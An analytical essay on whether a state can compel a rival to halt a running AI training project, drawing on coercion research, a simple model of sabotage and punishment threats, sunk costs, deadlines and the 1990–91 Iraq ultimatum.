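The political scientist Matthew Kroenig has argued the opposite, that nuclear superiority helps a state win crises. The two sides count different cases, because Kroenig used a general dataset of international crises, about 85 percent of which contain no coercive threat, according to Sechser and Fuhrmann. In one of these, the Congo crisis of 1964, Belgian paratroopers in American aircraft rescued hostages from rebels. The dataset's compilers recorded an American victory and a Soviet defeat because Moscow had denounced the rescue, although the United States had demanded nothing of the Soviets.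 Other studies treat the 1991 Gulf War as a crisis victory, although Iraq had rejected the ultimatum to leave Kuwait and the coalition had to expel its army.

These are good objections to using such data to measure threats. Kroenig could still be right that nuclear states tend to get their way, if opponents give in before anyone makes a demand. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to allow for this with a model that estimates both whether a state makes a threat and whether the threat works, and their result did not change. But such a model depends on measuring what leads states to make threats, and analysts can't observe a demand that a state never needed to make.

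A's situation resembles few of these cases. One major power threatened another in only 20 of the 242 pairs. The nearest precedent among the nuclear cases is from 1970, when the United States demanded that the Soviet Union stop building a submarine base in Cuba and the Soviets complied without a fight. South Africa made six threats in the 1980s to stop neighbouring states from supporting African National Congress rebels, and Sechser and Fuhrmann class all six as failures. A base is a single building site that aircraft can photograph, whereas support for rebels is scattered and easy to deny. A large training run is more like the base, and research by AI agents on small clusters is more like the support for rebels. One success and six failures are far too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that what A asks B to stop may matter more than whether B has already started.

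### Why the success rates are hard to compare

Even with perfect definitions, success rates for deterrence and compellence would be hard to compare. When deterrence works best, nothing happens, and observers may be unable to tell whether a government dropped a plan because it expected a threat or never had the plan. Lebow and Stein (1990) criticised two prominent studies by Huth and Bruce Russett on these grounds, arguing that scholars have trouble identifying successes and inferring what a would-be attacker intended. They had earlier suggested that many of the deterrent threats in the data answered ambiguous or nonexistent challenges, and that the studies therefore counted successes where nobody had needed deterring. Huth and Russett rejected this.

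Compliance with a compellent threat is easier to see than compliance with a deterrent one, because the target has to change something. Sechser also thought it unlikely that a state would demand something its target already meant to give up. That assumption is less safe with AI. OpenAI paused parts of its work several times in 2026 for its own reasons, and if A had demanded a halt around the time of one of those pauses, its government might well have claimed a victory.

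Scholars can also disagree about whether a threat is deterrence or compellence. In the 1950s the United States threatened China to protect Taiwan, and Americans considered this deterrence. Lebow and Stein argued that Beijing saw the threats as an attempt to force China to accept the division of its own country, which would make them compellence. Sechser's rule about material change classifies such cases consistently, but another reasonable rule would put them in the opposite category.

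The larger problem is selection. States decide when to threaten and when to defy a threat, so the threats in the historical record are not a random sample of those that states could have made. James Fearon showed that, as a result, alliances may be associated with failed deterrence in a list of crises, even though a formal alliance should strengthen deterrence by signaling that the defender cares about its ally. Cautious attackers leave the ally alone, and those that do start a crisis have already taken the alliance into account.

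Something similar may explain a puzzle in Sechser's data. States that outspent their target on the military succeeded in 59 of 163 episodes (36 percent), while those that spent less succeeded in 28 of 47 (60 percent). Perhaps weak states make a threat only when they are fairly sure it will work, while strong states also make threats that are less likely to work. Sechser has proposed another explanation that also fits the raw figures, which is that yielding to a powerful state does more damage to the target's reputation.

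### A worked example

Suppose that 100 governments each want an AI project that a rival opposes, with numbers invented for easy arithmetic. Half are lightly committed and half strongly committed. A threat makes a lightly committed government give up its project four times in five, and a strongly committed one once in five. These odds are the same whether the threat comes before or after work begins, so stopping a project is exactly as hard as preventing it.

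Each government faces a threat before it starts its project. Of the 50 lightly committed governments, 40 give up, as do 10 of the 50 strongly committed ones, so deterrence succeeds in 50 cases out of 100. The other 50 governments go ahead, and only 10 of them are lightly committed. Their rivals then demand a halt, with a threat just as strong as before. Eight of the 10 lightly committed governments comply, as do eight of the 40 strongly committed ones, so compellence succeeds in 16 cases out of 50, or 32 percent.

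Compelling a rival to stop now looks much harder than deterring it from starting, because the first round of threats already deterred most of the governments that were easy to move. Those that started anyway tended to be more stubborn to begin with, and starting work did not make any of them more so.

The gap can also be in the opposite direction. Suppose that 40 of the 50 deterred governments gave up quietly because they expected a threat, before anyone made one. A historian would then find 60 explicit warnings, of which 10 worked. Or suppose that rivals could tell which 10 of the running projects had lightly committed owners, and demanded a halt only from them.

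| What the historian counts | Successes | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every government that wanted a project, before the start | 50 of 100 | 50% |
| Only governments that received an explicit warning | 10 of 60 | 17% |
| Halt demands to every running project | 16 of 50 | 32% |
| Halt demands to lightly committed governments only | 8 of 10 | 80% |

All four rates come from the same governments and the same threats. The published gap between 41 percent for compellence and 50 or 59 percent for deterrence is small compared with what selection alone can produce, and nobody knows whether selection widened or narrowed it. Sechser and Fuhrmann observed that a definitive test of their own question would require handing out nuclear weapons at random. An equally clean test of Schelling's claim would require randomly choosing which governments receive a threat before they start and which receive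 it afterwards.

The example also separates the two meanings of "harder". If B has already defied a threat, A should expect B to be hard to stop, because four in five of the governments that defied one were strongly committed. But that expectation comes from what A learned by seeing B defy the threat. If nobody threatened B before it began, A learns much less from the fact that it began. All 100 governments would have started, and a demand to halt would then succeed with 50 of them, as often as deterrence did.

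This matters for AI because Hendrycks and colleagues proposed their sabotage threats only in 2025, when, by their own account, several projects aimed at superintelligence were already under way. The companies running them had not clearly defied anyone. The Soviets, by contrast, put missiles in Cuba after an American warning, which made them less likely to give in to coercion from the start.

### Why a running AI project might be easier to stop

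A running project has some features that help the state trying to stop it. One is that it has a physical location. To deter a project that doesn't exist yet, A has to describe every route B might take and watch all of them. Once a large training run is under way, A can name the building and threaten it specifically, and B's leaders can work out what they would lose. This advantage is much smaller for research by AI agents, which could move to other clusters.

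A project also reveals more about its owner's aims than a plan does. Officials write plans that nobody carries out, so an intelligence service that finds one has to guess whether the government means it. Tens of thousands of chips running for three months are better evidence. A can then save its threats for projects that worry it, and will find it easier to persuade allies to join in. However, the same run might produce a commercial product or a step towards superintelligence, so A would know that B was serious about the project but not what B wanted from it.

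The most important difference may be that B can easily reverse a pause. Many of the demands in Sechser's data were hard to meet halfway or take back. Of the 210 episodes, 123 involved territory, which a target can't easily recover once it has handed it over. Schelling's fifth premise is that the rival must trust the coercing state, but B would need little trust in A to try a two-week pause, because it could resume training within days if A broke its word.

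However, B can resume as easily when A stops paying attention as when A cheats, so the argument applies to getting a pause much more than to keeping one. A may have to repeat its demand, or maintain the threat, for years.

A running project also gives its owner something to trade. A government that has only a plan can offer to abandon it, but its rival may suspect that the plan was worthless or invented. B can offer to stop a real run in return for a matching halt by A, or for access to chips. This makes a deal easier to construct, and B's leaders could present it at home as an exchange. But such a deal also rewards B for starting the project. According to Norton, William Drennan, who wrote the chapter on North Korea in Art and Cronin's book, concluded that North Korea had successfully coerced the United States during the nuclear crisis. If A makes concessions to end one project, other governments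 may start projects to win concessions too.

Finally, Sechser and Fuhrmann's reasons why nuclear threats fail apply only partly to sabotage. A nuclear strike would ruin a disputed city that the coercer wants to take, whereas A only wants B's training run to end, and cutting the power achieves that. A would also lose far less by carrying out sabotage than by launching a nuclear attack, so the threat is easier to believe. And if A thinks that superintelligence would leave it at B's mercy, its survival is at stake. None of the coercing states in the nuclear failures faced that danger. Similarly, Art found in his review of cases that demonstrating the power to deny an opponent its goal worked better than limited punishment.

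One objection is that B may believe its survival depends on the project. If B thinks A is building superintelligence too, stopping could look like surrender. The ability to sabotage the run would then give A a good way to wreck the project by force, but little chance of persuading B to stop. In that case, B would probably have been hard to deter from starting as well, because the difficulty comes from how much B wants the result, which would be much the same the day before the run began as the day after.

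### The form of the claim that survives

Schelling's claim is strongest when the rival, the threat and the project are the same in both cases. A demand to stop then involves everything that a warning does, and also requires B to change course in a way that others may see. This extra requirement is unlikely to help A succeed, unless the project's existence also gives A a clearer target or B something to trade. The extra difficulty could still be small. No study described here measures it, because none compares matched rivals facing matched threats.

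The stronger claim that demands to stop generally fail while warnings generally work is poorly supported. Between 30 and 41 percent of the threats in Sechser's data succeeded, depending on whether the definition of success allows the coercing state to use force. That rate is too low for a state to be confident that a threat will work, but too high to call such threats futile. Selection effects bias the comparison with deterrence too heavily for it to add much evidence.

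For AI, whether stopping B is harder than preventing it from starting depends on what A demands. A short pause in a large training run might be no harder to obtain than a promise not to begin one, particularly if B never defied a warning. A lasting end to the work looks considerably harder to obtain, since B could resume within days and would have to keep choosing not to. Stopping dispersed research by AI agents looks harder still, though most of the same problems would apply to a warning not to start it.

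A still has good reason to warn B early, even if starting work does not make B more determined to continue. In the worked example, rivals that waited and then demanded a halt stopped 50 projects out of 100. Rivals that warned first, and demanded a halt from those that went ahead, prevented 50 and stopped another 16. The advantage comes from having two chances, and it assumes that a government that ignored the first threat might still listen to the second. B may ignore the second threat if the first turns out to be a bluff.

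## Money already spent and the size of threat needed

By the time A demands a halt, B has usually spent a lot of money it cannot get back. That alone can make a running project harder to stop than a planned one, even if B's government is no more stubborn than before. The size of this effect depends on what A threatens to do.

### The equal-cost objection

A's most direct threat is to sabotage the project. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, by Rehman and two other RAND researchers, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, objects that even a believable threat of this kind might not deter a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja quote its central claim, that halting "would entail essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack". B loses the project if it obeys, and also if it refuses and A's sabotage works. The threat therefore gives B little reason to obey, since A might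 be bluffing or the sabotage might fail.

Writing for MIRI, Abecassis added that B might not lose the project. He expected sabotage to cause delays, because developers can return to a saved copy and an attack on chips is unlikely to reach every chip. In tabletop exercises, where players act out a crisis, he found that the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects and both carried on more slowly, though he admitted that the sample was limited. A state that expects to dominate the world through its project, or to be dominated by a rival without it, has little reason to give up merely because it will finish late. Abecassis concluded that a strong enough threat would probably have to include punishment, such as attacks outside the AI industry, which would carry a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

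Hendrycks and Khoja reply that pressure can be useful even against a state that never stops. Such a state must spend money protecting its project, which leaves less for research. It also learns from escalating interference how worried its rivals are and how far they might go. If the threats apply to the riskiest methods, such as intelligence recursion, the state has a reason to choose safer ones. If it hardens the project and refuses to negotiate, its rivals learn that its intentions are hostile. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any government expecting all this would continue regardless.

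For a demand to halt, most of this reply amounts to accepting the objection. If A needs B's run to end, a slower run behind better defences is a failure, and those defences will also make later sabotage harder. The point about safer methods is stronger, and the reason is easier to see with numbers.

### A model of B's choice

In deterrence theory, as Schaub describes it in *When Is Deterrence Necessary?* (2009), a government compares the outcomes it expects from compliance and defiance. A threat of denial reduces what the government expects to gain from defiance, and a threat of punishment increases what it expects to lose. American military planners add a third element, convincing the other side that restraint will lead to an acceptable outcome. Schaub notes that theorists have given little thought to the benefits of restraint.

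The model below illustrates this comparison for an AI project. Its numbers are invented, and none of the writers discussed here proposed the model.

- V is the value to B of finishing the project.
- k is the full cost of the project, and r is the part of that cost still to pay.
- q is the chance that A carries out its threat.
- d is the chance that A's sabotage then stops the project.
- P is the punishment that A adds to the sabotage.
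- H is the residual value that B gets by complying.

Suppose first that B has not started. If it goes ahead, it pays k. The chance that A attacks and stops the project is q times d, so B finishes with probability 1 − qd. B also suffers the punishment with probability q. If B stays out, it gains and loses nothing. A's threat therefore deters B from starting if

(1 − qd)V − k − qP < 0

Now suppose that the project is running. B has already spent k − r and cannot recover it by stopping, so only the remaining cost counts. Stopping also leaves B with the residual value. B therefore halts if

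(1 − qd)V − r − qP < H

Suppose a project has V = 100, k = 30 and r = 5. If A threatens only sabotage and offers nothing, it can prevent the project when qd is above 0.70, but it can halt the project only when qd is above 0.95. At 0.94, B would pay 5 for a 6 percent chance of something worth 100, which is still worthwhile. This example illustrates the equal-cost objection, which applies much more strongly to a project that is nearly finished, because a government that gives in at that point saves only 5 instead of the 30 it would have saved before starting.

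A would rarely be that sure of success. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that A carries out its threat and a 50 percent chance that the sabotage then works, so q = 0.8 and d = 0.5. B then has a 60 percent chance of finishing the project if it defies A. A needs a punishment above 37.5 to prevent the project and above 68.75 to halt it. If complying leaves B with a residual value of 25, the punishment needed for a halt falls to 37.5.

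The two figures match because 25 is what B has already spent. In general, halting a project takes (k − r − H)/q more punishment than preventing one. A can make up the difference by threatening more, or by making sure that B gets something of value if it complies.

The next table starts from the same case, with no residual value, and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Punishment needed to prevent | Punishment needed to halt |
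| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 37.5 | 68.75 |
| Complying leaves B with 25 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Better defences cut d to 0.2 | 67.5 | 98.75 |
| A's threat is less believable, with q at 0.4 | 125 | 187.5 |
| Sabotage only delays B, and finishing late is worth 90 | 77.5 | 108.75 |
| Finishing is worth 1,000 | 712.5 | 743.75 |

The row on delay supports Abecassis. If B would lose only a tenth of the prize by finishing late, sabotage hardly matters to it, and A has to rely almost entirely on punishment. His argument is weaker if the race is close, because B could then lose its lead and most of what it hoped to win through a delay of a few months.

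When the prize is very large, the money B has already spent matters little. Preventing the project takes a punishment of 712.5, and halting it takes only 31.25 more. Anyone who believes that superintelligence would bring world dominance should therefore expect B to be extremely hard to stop, and almost as hard to deter beforehand.

The prize may be smaller than that. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argued that even a state with AGI could not safely invade a well-prepared nuclear power, and would gain only limited leverage over one. If V is 50 instead of 100, A can halt the project with a punishment just above 31.25. But if A's leaders agree with Fearon, they have less to fear from B's success and less reason to carry out the threat. If q then falls to 0.4, A needs a punishment above 87.5, more than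 in the original case. In the same collection, Mueller pointed out that decisions depend more on what leaders believe about AGI than on the facts. A would do best if its own leaders feared the project and B's leaders expected little from it, which is unlikely.

The model also supports Hendrycks and Khoja on safer methods. With q = 0.8, d = 0.5 and no punishment, B's expected payoff from carrying on is 55, so the threat of sabotage alone is far too weak to halt the project. But if A threatens to sabotage only fully autonomous research, and a slower method led by human researchers would be worth 60 to B after costs, B switches to the slower method even without a threat of punishment. This works only if A can tell the two methods apart and leaves the slower one alone.

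### Whether sabotage would happen and would work

Analysts disagree about q and d. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, gives reasons to think both are low. A state that attacks a rival's data centre risks retaliation. Since the United States has not ruled out a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. The attack might also fail, since the rival can rebuild data centres or move training elsewhere. If A doubts that its sabotage would work, it has less reason to try, so a low d can also lower q.

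Mazarr goes further in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also thinks a state that reached superintelligence before the attack could prevent it. A late demand to halt would then be weaker, because B would have little left to spend and A would have little time left to act. But A doesn't need to hit hundreds of targets to interrupt one training run in one building, so d is much higher for a demand that B end a particular run than for a demand that it give up frontier AI.

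Delaney estimated probabilities for the argument, with the United States as the builder and China as the saboteur. He gave a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gave a 60 percent chance that its attacks would set American AI back by at least six months. The combined probability is 42 percent, close to the 40 percent in the example, but a six-month setback is much less than the end of a project.

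On these figures, a threat of sabotage alone would fall far short of what A needs for a halt. Yet Delaney also gave a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down, mainly because he thinks Americans care much more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating the world, and that China would probably agree to restrain its own projects in return. In the model's terms, he expects P to be large, V to be modest and H to be worth having.

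A larger punishment is often less believable, however, because A may suffer from it too, as it would in a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend solely on threats of ballistic attack, which would be dangerously unstable. Suppose that better defences cut d to 0.2, and that A has to threaten something so drastic that q falls to 0.4. A then needs a punishment above 217.5 to halt the project, more than three times the original figure.

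In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommended making America's AI industry more resilient to discourage attacks on it. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller lists ways to do this, including concealment, hardened buildings and spare capacity in allied countries. He also explains that the defender pays most of the cost in advance, that security measures slow the research, and that an attacker can target whatever is left exposed. B might therefore spend a lot without lowering d much.

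### What happens if the assumptions fail

The model assumes that A attacks only once. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the viability of repeated sabotage among its open questions. If A could make three independent attempts, each with an even chance of success, d would rise from 0.5 to 0.875. With q still at 0.8, qd would be 0.70, which just reaches the level at which sabotage alone prevents a project from starting. More attempts could not raise qd above 0.8, short of the 0.95 needed for a halt, because B believes there is a 20 percent chance that A will not attack at all. To reach 0.95 without punishment or residual value, A would have to make its intention to attack more believable.

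Repeated attacks also help A by making B pay for repairs. If an attack raises B's remaining cost from 5 to 20, the qd needed for a halt falls from 0.95 to 0.80. Sabotage can thus undo some of the advantage B gained from the money it had already spent. But B may learn from each attack and become harder to hit.

The model also treats the project as certain to succeed if A leaves it alone. Real projects can fail for technical reasons, and the chance of failure usually falls as the work goes on. Suppose that B had a 70 percent chance of success at the outset but is now almost certain to succeed. A punishment of just over 15 would have prevented the project, while halting it still takes more than 68.75. Part of that difference comes from money already spent, and the rest comes from B learning that the project works. If the research goes badly, V falls instead, and B's leaders may even welcome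 a reason to stop.

The size of the threat A needs also depends on A's own plans. The example so far assumes that B loses only money if it fails to finish. If B also wants the project as protection against a superintelligence built by A, V might rise to 120. A would then need to threaten a punishment above 52.5 to prevent the project and above 83.75 to halt it once it is under way.

The residual value reduces the punishment needed only if B would lose it by refusing to halt. If B would keep its existing models and civilian chips even after defying A, they give it no reason to comply, and the punishment needed for a halt returns to 68.75. A matching halt by A is more useful because B gets it only by complying, provided B believes that A will carry it out.

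Finally, the model treats B as a single decision-maker who cares only about average results. Many governments are more cautious. As Abecassis notes, a high enough chance of losing a huge investment could deter a risk-averse government even if the gamble looked good on average. He adds that fear or ambition could push leaders the other way, especially with such an unfamiliar technology. In both cases, the punishment A needs would differ from the figures in the table.

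### Lower remaining cost

When people say that sunk costs make a project hard to stop, they may mean that finishing has become cheap, that leaders dislike accepting a loss, or that powerful people would suffer from a halt. The model includes only the first of these meanings.

A low remaining cost is a rational reason to continue a project. If a bridge will be worth 100 and needs 5 more to complete, it makes sense to complete it whether the builders have spent 25 or 2,500. It would be a mistake to continue merely because of the money already spent when the remaining cost exceeds the remaining benefit.

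The cost of finishing an AI project can be higher than the bills left to pay, because B also gives up the income it could earn by using the chips to run existing models for paying customers instead of for training. The more valuable the chips' other uses are, the more B saves by ending the run early.

Data centres also outlast training runs, so once B has built one, its next run requires far less new spending. If the next run costs 8 instead of 30, A needs a punishment above 65 to deter it, compared with 68.75 to halt the present one. Almost all the advantage of acting before a run begins is gone. A therefore has reason to make its deterrent threats before B builds the data centre. If B has already built it, demanding a halt to the present run may be little harder for A than waiting to deter the next one.

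### Reluctance to accept a loss

An earlier article by Schaub, *Deterrence, Compellence, and Prospect Theory*, examined why deterring might be easier than compelling. Under expected utility theory, in which people weigh each outcome by its probability, a demand to act is harder to enforce than a demand to refrain only if some outside factor differs between the two cases. One such factor is the lower remaining cost of a project already under way. Schaub used prospect theory to explain how compelling could be harder even without such a factor.

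According to prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often what they already have, and a loss affects them more than an equal gain. Before B starts, the finished project is only a possible gain. Once the work is well under way, B's leaders may think of the project as something they own, so giving it up feels like a loss. People also tend to gamble to avoid a certain loss. A halt demand gives B this kind of choice. It can accept the certain loss of the project or defy A and, in the example, face a 40 percent chance of losing it.

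A crude way to add loss aversion to the model is to count every loss twice. Before B starts the project, A's punishment would be a loss but giving up the project would only be a forgone gain, so the punishment needed to prevent the project halves, from 37.5 to 18.75. Once the project is running, giving it up is also a loss. Both sides of the comparison double, so A still needs a punishment of 68.75 to compel a halt. In this version of the model, loss aversion makes threats more effective only before the project starts.

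In Schaub's experiments, deterrence took less effort than expected and compellence took more. As the stakes and the threatened costs grew, the relative effort fell substantially for deterrence but only slightly for compellence. In the simple model, the difference between preventing and halting a project matters less as the prize grows. Schaub's findings suggest that higher stakes would instead widen the difference, which matters for superintelligence because the stakes are so high.

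It is unclear how far such findings apply to states. A government usually decides after arguments among ministers, advisers and generals, who might correct or reinforce one another's reluctance to accept a loss. New leaders may also feel no attachment to their predecessors' project. Findings by the political scientist Jeffrey Berejikian suggest that the public's attitude to risk is less rigid than some research on deterrence has assumed, but they do not cover leaders.

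It is hard to tell from the historical record whether loss aversion keeps governments from halting projects. Leaders who keep paying for a troubled project may be unwilling to accept a loss, but they may also expect the project to succeed or be protecting their jobs. Loss aversion is a plausible reason to expect B to resist a halt, but A should not base the size of its threat on it.

### The people who would lose from a halt

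A halt can be acceptable for B as a country but ruinous for some groups within it. According to Schaub, an outsider would need to know which of these groups the leaders depend on, how much each can help or hurt the leaders, what each thinks of the disputed policy, and whether the leaders could replace one group's support with another's.

AI projects create groups with a lot to lose. Hendrycks and Khoja note that frontier development requires billions of dollars of hardware, and Mazarr describes the pace of AI investment in both the United States and China as "breakneck". Investors supply that money because they expect later models to earn it back, and their lenders expect repayment on schedule whatever A demands.

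Suppose a company in B has borrowed $20 billion to build a data centre. Its existing models bring in $3 billion a year after running costs, and its debt payments come to $4 billion a year. It expects its next model to raise that income to $10 billion, and needs to spend $1 billion more to finish training it. If B's government orders a halt, the company will fall short by $1 billion a year and may go bankrupt. The government might readily accept that to avoid a conflict with A, but the company's owners, lenders and employees would probably fight the order.

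The company is resisting because of the payments it still owes and the income it would lose by halting, not because it has already spent $20 billion. If the government took over the debt, the company could survive on its existing models, and its lenders would have little reason to object to a halt. The owners would still lose the profits they had hoped for, so they might want compensation too.

Officials can have similar interests. A minister who promised that the project would make B safe may have to resign if it ends with nothing to show, and continuing the project would delay that risk. The minister's career is a future stake, like the company's debts, and it may affect the decision more than anything B as a whole stands to lose.

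When private companies run the project, stopping it can also look like the risky choice to their government. Abecassis suggests that a government may let its companies keep working towards superintelligence because it fears that any interference would spoil its chance of winning. If the state ran the project itself, its leaders would have to approve the spending and could not avoid the decision so easily.

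These interests don't all favour continuing. A company behind in the race might welcome a halt that kept its competitor from pulling further ahead, and one that mainly sells existing models would lose little. Banks with large foreign businesses would have good reason to support a halt if A threatened them with sanctions. A can therefore sometimes gain more by aiming a punishment at people with influence over B's government than by making it larger.

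A would also benefit from knowing which of these effects is making B resist, because each would lead B to react differently to sabotage. Suppose A wrecks half of B's training run. If B was continuing only because little remained to pay, it should now be more willing to stop, since it would have to pay again for the lost work. If B's leaders cannot accept a loss, the damage might make them more determined to win back what they had. If the company's debts are the problem, its owners will probably ask the government to pay for the repairs, and B's willingness to stop will depend on whether the government agrees.

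## Setting a deadline

Even if A's threat is large enough, B can keep asking for more time. The training run continues while B's government studies the demand, so delay gives B the same result as refusal. Schelling therefore insisted on a deadline. He compared a threat without one to Zeno's tortoise, which covers ever smaller parts of the remaining distance and never arrives, so nobody has to get out of its way. *Credible Commitments*, a set of lecture notes, uses Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, as a warning. When the Soviets put off his questions about Cuba in 1962, he set no deadline and said he would wait for an answer until hell froze over.

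A date that comes too soon is just as useless, because B cannot comply in time and gains nothing by trying. Schelling pointed out that it makes no sense to threaten to bomb Cuba next Thursday unless the Russians are out by next month. The United States likewise could not plan a six-week bombing campaign in North Vietnam that would end once the guerrillas had been quiet for six months.

The demand therefore has to fit the time available. Schelling argued that a state moving from slow pressure to an intense crisis has to change its demand to something the target can do quickly. A rival can end a training run quickly, but keeping it stopped takes years. For lasting obligations like this, Schelling thought the coercing state needs a pledge, a hostage or a threat it can repeat. British officers who bombed the villages of rebellious Arab tribes demanded actual hostages, partly so they could enforce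 the terms later without more bombing.

### How a deadline binds the side that sets it

An ultimatum adds a time limit to a demand and a threat, and the limit puts pressure on both sides. If B is still training after the deadline, A has to carry out its threat or show that it was bluffing. George and Simons think President Johnson may have avoided giving North Vietnam an ultimatum in early 1965 for this reason. He did not want to order all-out air attacks, which might have brought in China and the Soviet Union, and a refusal would have exposed the threat as a bluff.

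Being bound can also help A, because B has more reason to believe the threat if it knows that A would be embarrassed to do nothing. In the earlier model, doubling the chance that A acts cut the punishment needed for a halt by more than half. A public deadline might have a similar effect, though nobody has measured its size.

George and Simons list three other risks of an ultimatum. The opponent may refuse because giving in would be humiliating, may start a war itself, or may accept only part of the demand and hope that the coercing state settles for that. Partial acceptance would be particularly easy for B. It could shut down its largest training run on the last day and keep several smaller ones going, and A would then have to decide whether to attack a rival that had partly complied.

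Scholars disagree about how serious these risks are. Sweijs's *The Use and Utility of Ultimata in Coercive Diplomacy* examines 87 ultimatums from 1920 to 2020, each combining a demand with a deadline and a threat of violence. It concludes that the conventional view of ultimatums as risky is wrong. Peter Viggo Jakobsen, another scholar of coercion, took the book to show that they succeed far more often than people believe. But selection is a problem here too. If governments issue ultimatums mainly when they expect to win, a good overall record is weak evidence that one would work against a nuclear-armed rival.

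### The feasible window

A workable deadline must give B enough time to comply and leave A enough time to act if B refuses. The calculation below illustrates this with invented numbers, and none of the writers discussed here proposed it.

Suppose B needs two weeks to decide, one week to stop and six weeks to show that it has stopped. The deadline then has to be at least nine weeks away. Suppose A also expects B to reach the capability A fears in 16 weeks. If B refuses, A needs four weeks to confirm this, agree on a response and carry out the sabotage. The deadline can therefore be anywhere from 9 to 12 weeks away.

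If B could reach the capability in 10 weeks, A would have to set the deadline no later than week 6. B cannot finish complying before week 9, so no deadline works. With these figures, A has to send its demand at least 13 weeks before B could reach the capability, and any time A's government spends arguing leaves less time to send it.

| Case | Earliest workable deadline | Latest workable deadline |
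| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability expected in 16 weeks | Week 9 | Week 12 |
| The same, but A spends four weeks deciding to send the demand | Week 9 | Week 8, so none works |
| Capability possible in 10 weeks | Week 9 | Week 6, so none works |
| The same, but A has prepared its sabotage and needs one week | Week 9 | Week 9 |
| Capability possible in 10 weeks, and A accepts proof that takes two weeks | Week 5 | Week 6 |

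In the second row, the weeks run from the day A sends the demand. The last two rows show how A could reopen a closed window. A could prepare its attack in advance, although B might notice the preparations and expect an attack whether or not it complied. A could also accept quicker but weaker proof that B has halted, which would make it easier for B to cheat.

The calculation also assumes that A's forecast is exact. If 16 weeks is only A's median estimate, the capability has an even chance of arriving sooner. With a deadline in week 12, A would finish its attack in week 16 and have an even chance of being too late. A deadline in week 9 would reduce that risk, but B could not meet an earlier one. A may therefore have to accept a substantial chance of failure even when a window exists.

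### Iraq and the 15 January deadline

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the UN Security Council imposed increasingly severe economic sanctions and then issued an ultimatum. Its *Resolution 678* (1990) gave Iraq "one final opportunity" to leave and set a deadline of 15 January 1991, 47 days away. If Iraq had not fully complied by then, states working with Kuwait could use "all necessary means" to enforce the demand. The council passed the resolution by 12 votes to 2, with one abstention, according to the Institute for Palestine Studies' *Thursday, November 29, 1990*.

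President Bush chose to threaten war partly because he doubted that the coalition would hold together long enough for sanctions to work. George and Simons report that the date at first marked the point after which an attack could come at any time, and did not commit anyone to attack on 16 January. As it approached, the American government increasingly treated it as a real deadline.

Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, could find evidence for and against an attack. On the day of the vote, the Pentagon ordered 300 more warplanes to the region, for a total of 1,200. The same day, House leaders of both parties advised Bush not to ask Congress to authorise force, because they could not guarantee strong bipartisan support.

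The coalition used the remaining time for talks but offered Iraq little beyond the chance to leave without being attacked. GulfLINK (1996), an American chronology of the war, records that Iraq accepted an American proposal for the two foreign ministers to meet in Geneva. They met on 9 January but failed to agree. On 13 January the UN Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, met Saddam in Baghdad, and Iraq again refused to withdraw.

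Iraq probably had enough time to comply at the start, since its army only had to drive back across a shared border. The Secretary-General visited two days before the deadline, when a complete withdrawal was probably no longer practical. Late talks could have produced only the beginning of a withdrawal. American officials feared a partial or conditional withdrawal, which journalists called the administration's "nightmare scenario", because it would have weakened the pressure on Iraq while letting Saddam keep some of his gains.

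Scholars still disagree about why Iraq stayed in Kuwait. George and Simons wrote in 1994 that Saddam probably found acceptance humiliating and politically dangerous, but that the evidence did not allow a firm answer. They were unsure whether the deadline felt urgent to him at all. In the chapter on the crisis in their collection, Richard Herrmann argued that Saddam expected Arab politics and Islamic feeling to break up the coalition, and that the remaining Western states would then have to negotiate.

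Iraqi records captured after the 2003 invasion make it less likely that Saddam simply thought the threat was a bluff. In a recording dated 15 January 1991, Iraq's leaders discussed the American attack they expected (Wilson Center, *Saddam Hussein and the Revolutionary Command Council Discussing the Iraqi Invasion*). *Iraq versus the United States*, a study based on such records, found that they also prepared for a possible nuclear strike in case they had misjudged what would provoke one. But the recording is from the last day, so it does not show what Saddam believed in early December, when he still had time to leave Kuwait.

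He may also have thought that leaving Kuwait would not make him safe. *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered* (2023) argues that he expected about five years of unchecked American power after the Cold War and feared how the United States and Israel would use it. The article is about why he invaded, so it is only indirect evidence about the deadline. If it is right, more time would not have changed his answer.

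Bombing brought Iraq closer to complying than the deadline had, but not to full compliance. According to a Washington Institute analysis written during the war, Saddam mentioned withdrawal only after massive destruction, and he attached so many conditions that his statement was just an opening bid.

### How fast the capability could arrive

In 1990 the UN Security Council could choose its deadline for Iraq to leave Kuwait fairly freely, because Iraq already held the country and was not about to gain anything that would make an attack impossible. An advanced AI project might give a rival such an advantage, so the side demanding a halt has to set its deadline by working back from its estimate of the rival's progress.

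A can use measurements of AI progress to estimate its rate, but they don't give a date for the deadline. Barnett cites a range of 3 to 60 for the factor by which algorithms improve each year, and the table below shows how much that range matters to A. In the table, B has less computing power than a dangerous model would need today, adds no chips, and waits for better algorithms to close the gap. A again needs four weeks to act.

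| Computation needed today, compared with what B has | Time to close the gap, slowest rate | Time to close the gap, fastest rate | Latest deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times as much | 109 weeks | 29 weeks | Week 105 or week 25 |
| 3 times as much | 52 weeks | 14 weeks | Week 48 or week 10 |
| Twice as much | 33 weeks | 9 weeks | Week 29 or week 5 |

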